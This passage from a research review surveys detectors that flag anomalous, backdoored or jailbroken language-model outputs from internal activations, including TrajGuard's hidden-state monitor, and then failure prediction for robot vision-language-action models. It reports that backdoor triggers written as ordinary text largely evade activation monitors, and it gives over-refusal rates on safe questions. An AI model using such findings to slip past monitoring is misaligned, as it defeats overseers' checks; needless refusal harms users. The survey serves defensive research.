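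| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.878 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | – | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemispheres | 0.997 | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.993 | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.999 | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
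| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The "best" columns are optimistic, because someone choosing a detector in advance does not know which will perform best. Even so, every detector failed on the science questions, and all of them did poorly on Llama outside arithmetic.

Some of these failures come from problems with the test. Llama never learned the faulty rule for the science, hemisphere and implication tasks, so there was nothing to detect. On the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the hard test examples, so Alice's test questions looked abnormal too. The population task had a similar flaw. The clearest failure is on the sentiment task, where Llama did behave differently for Bob-like names but no detector in the table exceeded 0.741.

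Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that could examine the unlabelled test data in bulk. The best averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, but it needs a batch that already contains the abnormal cases. It could therefore help clean up a training set, but not catch the first bad output after a model's release.

Changing the score made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. A different kind of feature, the estimated effect of each attention head on the final answer, gave less correlated results (0.60), but simply joining it to the activations did not improve detection.

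The detectors in these tests seem to have responded to the context in which the quirk was supposed to appear, whether or not it produced an error. A high AUROC therefore does not mean that a detector finds wrong answers, and an alarm from one is a reason to check the answer rather than evidence that it is wrong. Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and on those questions Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.790 where Bob was wrong. On modular addition, Mistral hardly changed its behaviour for Bob-like names, yet the best detector separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly.

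The context that triggers a harmful output can also be hard to detect. Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B to give a fixed hostile reply whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt, and Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.943. When the trigger was instead a biography of a software engineer, the AUROC fell to 0.554. Such a biography is ordinary text, so it probably changes the activations very little.

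Their own method makes about 1,000 slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how the model's loss on its own answer varies across them, rather than measuring position in activation space. If the answer depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs, so a low correlation triggers an alarm. The method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on the biography test but took about 12 seconds per example, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the detectors based on activations.

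### Following an answer as the model writes it

The detectors so far judge a prompt or a reply at a single moment. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, follow the hidden states while the model writes. They also give the detector examples of harmful requests, so it measures whether the text is becoming more like those, and not only whether it is unusual. It works as follows:

1. Run 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model. At each of eight chosen layers, reduce the hidden states to 64 principal components and fit one Gaussian to each group.
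2. For every new token, compute the Mahalanobis distance to the harmless group minus the distance to the harmful group. A positive result means that the hidden state is closer to the harmful group.
3. Smooth this difference over the last eight tokens and average it over the layers. Then update a running score, which keeps 80% of its old value and takes 20% from the new one.
4. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, pause the answer.
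5. Ask a language model to read the prompt and the partial answer and judge whether it is safe. If so, reset the score and continue. Otherwise, stop.

The smoothing delays the pause. Suppose the averaged difference jumps from 0 to 3 and stays there, and the threshold is 2. The running score is 0.6 after one token, 1.08 after two and about 2.02 after five. It has to stay above 2 for three tokens, so the pause comes at the seventh token.

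Liu and colleagues found that the hidden states of disguised harmful requests often overlapped with those of harmless requests at the end of the prompt, but drifted towards the harmful group as the model wrote its answer. This may be because a model has to represent what instructions are for in order to make them usable. The drift began almost immediately in Vicuna 7B, but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

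They tested the system on 12 methods of getting a model to answer harmful requests. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table shows the share it rated fully harmful. Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model, screened the prompts.

| Model | No defence | Qwen3Guard | TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 9% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B | 75% | 8% | 5% |

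TrajGuard's reported average defence rate of 95% includes attempts that would have failed without it. It reduced the average share of harmful answers from about 65% to 5%, preventing about 92% of them. It did somewhat better than Qwen3Guard on three models and slightly worse on the fourth. Its larger advantage was speed, since it added 5.2 milliseconds per token and Qwen3Guard added 42.8.

**False alarms.** TrajGuard blocked none of 200 everyday instructions given to Vicuna. On 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, it raised the rate of wrongful refusals by 1.5 percentage points, or about four questions. Without any defence, Vicuna refused 37% of these questions.

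Most of this selectivity comes from the judge in step 5. The hidden-state score alone raised false alarms on harmless prompts by 18.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the full system. Calling the judge every 40 tokens and ignoring the hidden states also gave 1.0, but took 750 milliseconds per answer instead of 190. For harmless prompts, then, the hidden-state score reduced how often the judge ran but did not make the final decision more accurate.

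TrajGuard stopped the answer after about 18 to 33 tokens on average for most of the 12 methods. The slowest average was 86 tokens, in a test that limited answers to 128. A system that shows each word as the model produces it may therefore display a good part of a harmful answer before TrajGuard stops it.

The moment of the alarm also does not show where the harm begins. *TRACE* (2026) makes this point about its own detector, which learned from labels for whole answers. For each token i, it estimates a conditional risk q_i, and the total risk after t tokens is

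R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_t).

This total can never fall. If every token has a risk of 1%, the total reaches 63% after 100 tokens. The detector will therefore flag long harmless answers unless it assigns each of their tokens a risk very close to zero.

Liu and colleagues expect that TrajGuard may need separate reference examples for fields such as medicine and law. Inputs optimised against such a detector can make it less effective.

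### Why most alarms may be false

In these experiments, harmful examples make up a large share of the test data. In ordinary use they may be rare, which greatly changes what an alarm means. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 95 of them.
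- 99,900 are harmless, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.

That makes 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of outputs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Catching all 100 harmful outputs would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, about 16% of alarms would be real, and with a rate just under one in 1,000, half would be. Chen and colleagues' supervised probes caught 91% to 96% of unsafe examples at a 5% false-alarm rate, but by this calculation about 98% of their alarms would be false.

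AUROC can hide this problem because it averages over all thresholds, including many that are impractical. On Ministral 8B, a one-class SVM detector had a lower AUROC than Mahalanobis distance (0.829 against 0.892). Yet at a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 69% of the unsafe examples, while Mahalanobis distance caught 46%.

A detector like the one in the example would be much better suited to choosing which outputs to review than to blocking answers automatically, since it would flag one harmless answer in 20. Reviewers who read only the flagged outputs would read about 5% of the total and see 95% of the harmful ones, so harmful outputs would be about 19 times as common in what they read as in the full set. This assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, but Chen and colleagues' results with new harmless datasets suggest that it could rise sharply when users change topic.

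The first check can also be automatic. Keenan and colleagues suggest selecting candidates for their slower method with an activation-based detector that takes little compute. At 12 seconds each, checking the 5,090 flagged outputs would take about 17 hours on one processor, whereas checking all 100,000 would take about two weeks. TrajGuard's judge has a similar role and removed about 95% of the false alarms. If a second check in the example also removed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about 86 of the remaining 335 alarms would be real, or roughly one in four.

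A second check adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it supervises. In the main tests, TrajGuard used the model writing the answer as its own judge. Liu and colleagues also tried a separate safety model that they had trained on examples of the two hardest methods. With this model as the judge, the share of harmful answers from Mistral 7B fell from 19% to 10% for one method and from 19% to 6% for the other.

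## Can a robot's internal features predict that it will fail?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put both moka pots on the stove", into a short sequence of robot movements. The robot makes some or all of these movements, the cameras record the result, and the model computes the next sequence. Each cycle produces new internal activations, so one attempt at a task (a run) traces a path through feature space.

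A robot can make a mistake long before a run ends. For example, its gripper may close beside a pot instead of around it, and the arm may then move to the stove without the pot. A detector that caught the mistake quickly could pause the robot or call a person. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed in up to 90% of runs on familiar tasks but only 30% to 60% on new ones, so the detector also has to work on tasks that were not in its training data.

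### A shared failure zone

Gu and colleagues ran the vision-language-action model π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks, and plotted its last-layer features in two dimensions. Features from failing runs of different tasks clustered in one region, which they call the failure zone. In one example, the run's features stayed outside the zone until the robot dropped a pot, then moved into it.

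The zone appeared because this model usually failed in the same way, whatever the task. Its movements became unstable and the arm ended up in an odd position outside the camera's view. Another VLA, OpenVLA, more often froze or shook in place, and its failures formed small clusters scattered across the map. On a real robot arm, successes and failures did not visibly separate.

Gu and colleagues built a detector by training a small network to convert each feature vector into a number between 0 and 1, then keeping a running total of these numbers during each run. Training needed only one label per run, success or failure. They compared this detector with Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances adapted to use the same labels. The score for these was the distance to features from successful runs minus the distance to features from failed ones. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failed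 runs, on tasks used in training ("seen") and tasks left out of it ("new").

| VLA and simulator | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, new | k-NN, seen | k-NN, new | SAFE, seen | SAFE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.620 | 0.589 | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.727 | 0.735 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.936 | 0.838 | 0.921 | 0.846 | 0.901 | 0.804 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.771 | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.703 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
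| π0, SimplerEnv | 0.884 | 0.528 | 0.902 | 0.713 | 0.895 | 0.848 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.675 | 0.813 | 0.739 | 0.814 | 0.780 |

On seen tasks, the trained network did no better than k-NN. Its four-point lead on new tasks comes mostly from SimplerEnv; across the three LIBERO tests, it averaged 0.757, compared with 0.748 for k-NN.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Gu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses successful runs held back from training. In its simplest form, the method takes the highest score, or peak, from each of these runs. Suppose there are 19 runs, and the user will accept false alarms on 10% of successful runs. The threshold is then the 18th-lowest peak. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its peak is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, and it exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a 10% chance.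 Gu and colleagues use a version in which the threshold changes during the run.

The guarantee can fail when scores on a new task differ from those on the calibration tasks. On three of five benchmarks, successful runs on new tasks set off more false alarms than the chosen limit allowed. The guarantee also covers only false alarms, so a detector that gave every run a random score would satisfy it while missing most failures.

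Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, choose a detection threshold that limits both the false-alarm rate and the share of failures that the detector does not flag in time. If no threshold meets both limits, their method returns none. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments with different training and test tasks, depending on the limits. In the remaining experiments, both limits always held on seen tasks, and the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases on new ones. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of cases on seen tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Part of this gap may arise because the method's results exclude the experiments where it returned no threshold, presumably the hardest ones, while the conformal threshold's results include them.

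### Could elapsed time or the task explain the results?

LIBERO ends a successful run as soon as the robot finishes the task, but lets a failing run continue to the time limit. A detector that only counted steps would therefore have a perfect AUROC. To prevent this, Gu and colleagues scored every run of a task at the length of the shortest one. They describe this correction only for the AUROCs, so the failure zone on the map may partly consist of late steps.

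Their real-robot test rules out both explanations. Each of its 13 tasks had 30 successes and 30 failures, and all runs of a task had the same length, so neither elapsed time nor the task could be used to predict the outcome. The AUROC on new tasks was at most 0.64, although more varied failures may also have made this test harder. In SimplerEnv, where the new tasks had similar controls, the AUROC was 0.848. However, successful runs in SimplerEnv continue after the robot has finished, so the detector may partly be detecting task completion.

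Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, report an AUROC of 0.991 for detecting failures of one VLA on LIBERO. On two tasks in another simulator, RoboTwin, they scored only the opening frames, where a run's length gives no clue to the outcome. The AUROC was 0.72 on one task and 0.58 on the other, lifting a pot, where most failures happened after those frames, so there was often nothing to detect yet.

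In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, and its success rate ranged from 12% to 80% depending on the task. A classifier using OpenVLA's features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.68 in the first 80 steps. But ranking the runs only by their task's failure rate gives an AUROC of about 0.70. The early signal may therefore reflect which task the robot is doing rather than how well it is doing it.

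*CalVLA* (2026) describes a partial remedy: training on pairs of steps from successful and failed runs of the same task, with both steps at nearly the same fraction of the way through their runs. This controls for the task but not fully for the number of steps elapsed. The 500 OpenVLA runs in that study averaged 406 steps. If all 257 failures lasted the usual 520 steps, the successes averaged about 285, so the halfway point is step 260 in a failed run but about step 143 in a successful run of average length.

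In *WorldGuide*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a world model, a network that predicts the features of future camera images from the current image and the planned movements. They first train it on successful and failed runs. They then train it on pairs of similar-looking segments from the same task, one successful and one failed, to push the predicted features of each pair apart.

On one block-stacking task, a linear classifier using the world model's features separated 22 successful runs from 20 that ran out of time, with an AUROC of 1.000. Differences between tasks can't explain this, because all the runs were of the same task. But the AUROC was already 0.997 in the early part of the runs, when little should have gone wrong, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible, perhaps in how the researchers produced the runs. The features also separated early from late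 parts of successful runs with an AUROC of 0.972, so they contain a lot of information about progress. The paper also gives conflicting counts, describing the same comparison elsewhere as 17 failures against 92 successes.

A larger test on LIBERO is more convincing. It used 109 failed and 100 successful runs from matching tasks, with the features standardized within each task. The AUROC was 0.81 before the paired training and 0.87 after it. After that training, the AUROC was only 0.60 early in the runs but 0.85 close to the failure, as we would expect if the features reflected the mistake itself.

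Careful matching also helped when Liu and colleagues used the world model to train a robot. The robot succeeded in 85.7% of RoboTwin runs with matched pairs and 83.0% without paired training. With random pairs of successes and failures from the same task, it succeeded in only 78.3%, perhaps because the model learned irrelevant differences between them.

### How early is the warning?

An alarm is most useful while the robot can still recover. To find out when recovery was still possible, Rogers and colleagues restored saved simulator states from failed runs and let OpenVLA continue from each about four times, with some randomness in its movements. They define the point of no return as the point after which no tested state led to success in more than 10% of attempts. Before that point, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). They matched the successful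 runs by time but not by task, so task identity could explain much of this result too.

The table shows the trade-off between false and timely alarms on 95 test runs.

| Predicted failure probability needed for an alarm | Successful runs flagged | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning for those failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
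| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

Podolinsky and colleagues trained their detector on what comes before a failure. They had Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, watch videos of failed runs and mark when each mistake became apparent. They discarded everything after that moment, reasoning that later features describe a run that has already failed.

The score is the share of failures flagged by the time of the mistake, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A detector that flagged failures in time only as often as it flagged successful runs would score 20%. In the table, Mahalanobis distance again compares distances to successful and failed training runs, and SAFE is the version with a recurrent network.

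| Test | Mahalanobis, seen | Mahalanobis, new | SAFE, seen | SAFE, new | Podolinsky and colleagues, seen | Podolinsky and colleagues, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 85.7% | 40.2% | 75.5% | 34.9% | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 69.6% | 30.6% | 64.6% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 71.2% | 15.9% | 62.5% | 30.1% | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Real robot | 43.0% | 19.6% | 44.5% | 25.1% | 47.6% | 25.8% |

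Mahalanobis distance did best in all three simulated tests on seen tasks but scored below 20% when the robot needed a new skill. Training on the period before the mistake helped most in that case. On a new task with the real robot, no detector scored much above 20%.

Ahmed and colleagues' detector usually responds to a failure after it has begun. With π0.5, the median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began. Across their LIBERO tests, the median delays ranged from 10 to 28 steps. A rule that raised an alarm when a run lasted longer than 95% of successful ones had median delays of 49 to 158 steps, so the detector was doing more than timing the run.

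### Identifying what went wrong

A useful alarm might also show what to correct. Ahmed and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks each activation vector into a few features. They give a feature a name, such as "gripper closing next", only if that name is accurate almost every time the feature is active, and then check it on new runs. If "gripper closing next" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the robot may be about to close its gripper too early.

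The researchers tested whether these features affect movement by holding individual features at a high value while the robot ran. In OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the direction in the feature's name for 12 of 14 movement features. In π0.5, it moved the arm the opposite way, so a name can correctly describe when a feature is active but not what the feature does. A language model also wrote short diagnoses from the active features, but it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures.

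Some features that seem to indicate failure may only identify a difficult task. For each of three of the five features that Rogers and colleagues linked most strongly to failure, the 30 runs that activated it most all came from the task with two moka pots, and only one of them succeeded. But OpenVLA succeeds at this task only 12% of the time, so 30 random runs of it would include just three or four successes. Another feature is more promising because its top 30 runs came from four tasks and 29 of those runs failed. It tended to be active when the robot was almost still near the object it was supposed to move.

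Podolinsky and colleagues directly predict which of ten failure types will occur. Averaged equally over the types, their accuracy on new simulated tasks was up to 79% higher than the accuracy of always guessing the most common type. If all ten types occurred in the test, guessing this way would score 10%, so their best accuracy would be about 18%.

### Distance without failed runs

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) needs no failed runs because it measures Mahalanobis distance from the VLA's own training data. A robot can also fail when this distance is small, so the method adds a second alarm for when the movements planned in one cycle disagree with those planned in the next.

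The better alarm depended on the real-world task. With a VLA called X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for distance and 0.97 for consistency on a task with cups. On a task with a drawer, it was 0.90 for distance and 0.83 for consistency. Combining the alarms gave 0.93 on the cups task and 0.91 on the drawer task, but only 0.63 on the cups task with π0.5.

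Distance can also seem to predict failure better than it does. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that reads industrial gauges. They trained one world model on successful videos and another on known failures, such as a partly hidden gauge. They used 45 successful and 37 failed calibration videos to set a threshold for each model, and classified a video as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it exceeded both thresholds. Typical OOD videos had glare or blur.

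Mahalanobis distance caught all 53 OOD test videos at every threshold, but so would a detector that rejected everything outside its calibration set. Ho and colleagues warn that Mahalanobis distance was prone to overfitting the calibration set and could reject good videos that merely looked different.

The distance's results on ordinary videos give little reassurance. When thresholds were set to accept 90%, 95% and 100% of the calibration videos, its accuracy was exactly 90%, 95% and 100%. These figures may not describe the test set, which had 45 successes and 37 failures, because 90% of either count is not a whole number.

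The world model's prediction error was more reliable, with about 91% accuracy on each of the three classes. At a slightly higher threshold, it classified videos about 1.8 to 3.5 seconds before a human observer did. In the live demonstration, though, each classification took about three minutes, mostly because of network delays.

### What labelled failures add, and what they cost

A robot's internal features can be far from those of earlier successes because the robot is failing or merely because the task is new. Using failed runs as well lets a detector flag states that resemble known failures. This helps when robots fail in similar ways on different tasks, as π0-FAST did when its arm left the camera's view, but it is of limited help when a robot fails in a new way. The distance detectors tested by Gu and colleagues and by Podolinsky and colleagues used failed runs, and most still did much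 worse on new tasks.

Failures are also scarce when a VLA works well. *SAFECAST* (2026) lists 436 successes and 16 failures in one training set. Altering the images or instructions and running the robot again raised the failure rate from 4% to 17% (15 of 87 runs). Gu and colleagues collected 390 failed and 390 successful runs on a real robot for the test in which the AUROC on new tasks was at most 0.64.

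Labelling costs much less than it used to. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a label for every moment of a run, and a person would take far longer to add these than to mark the whole run as a success or failure. But Podolinsky and colleagues used Gemini to label 3,180 runs for under $50, or about one cent per failed run. On real hardware, producing the failures costs more than labelling them, because it takes robot time and can damage equipment.
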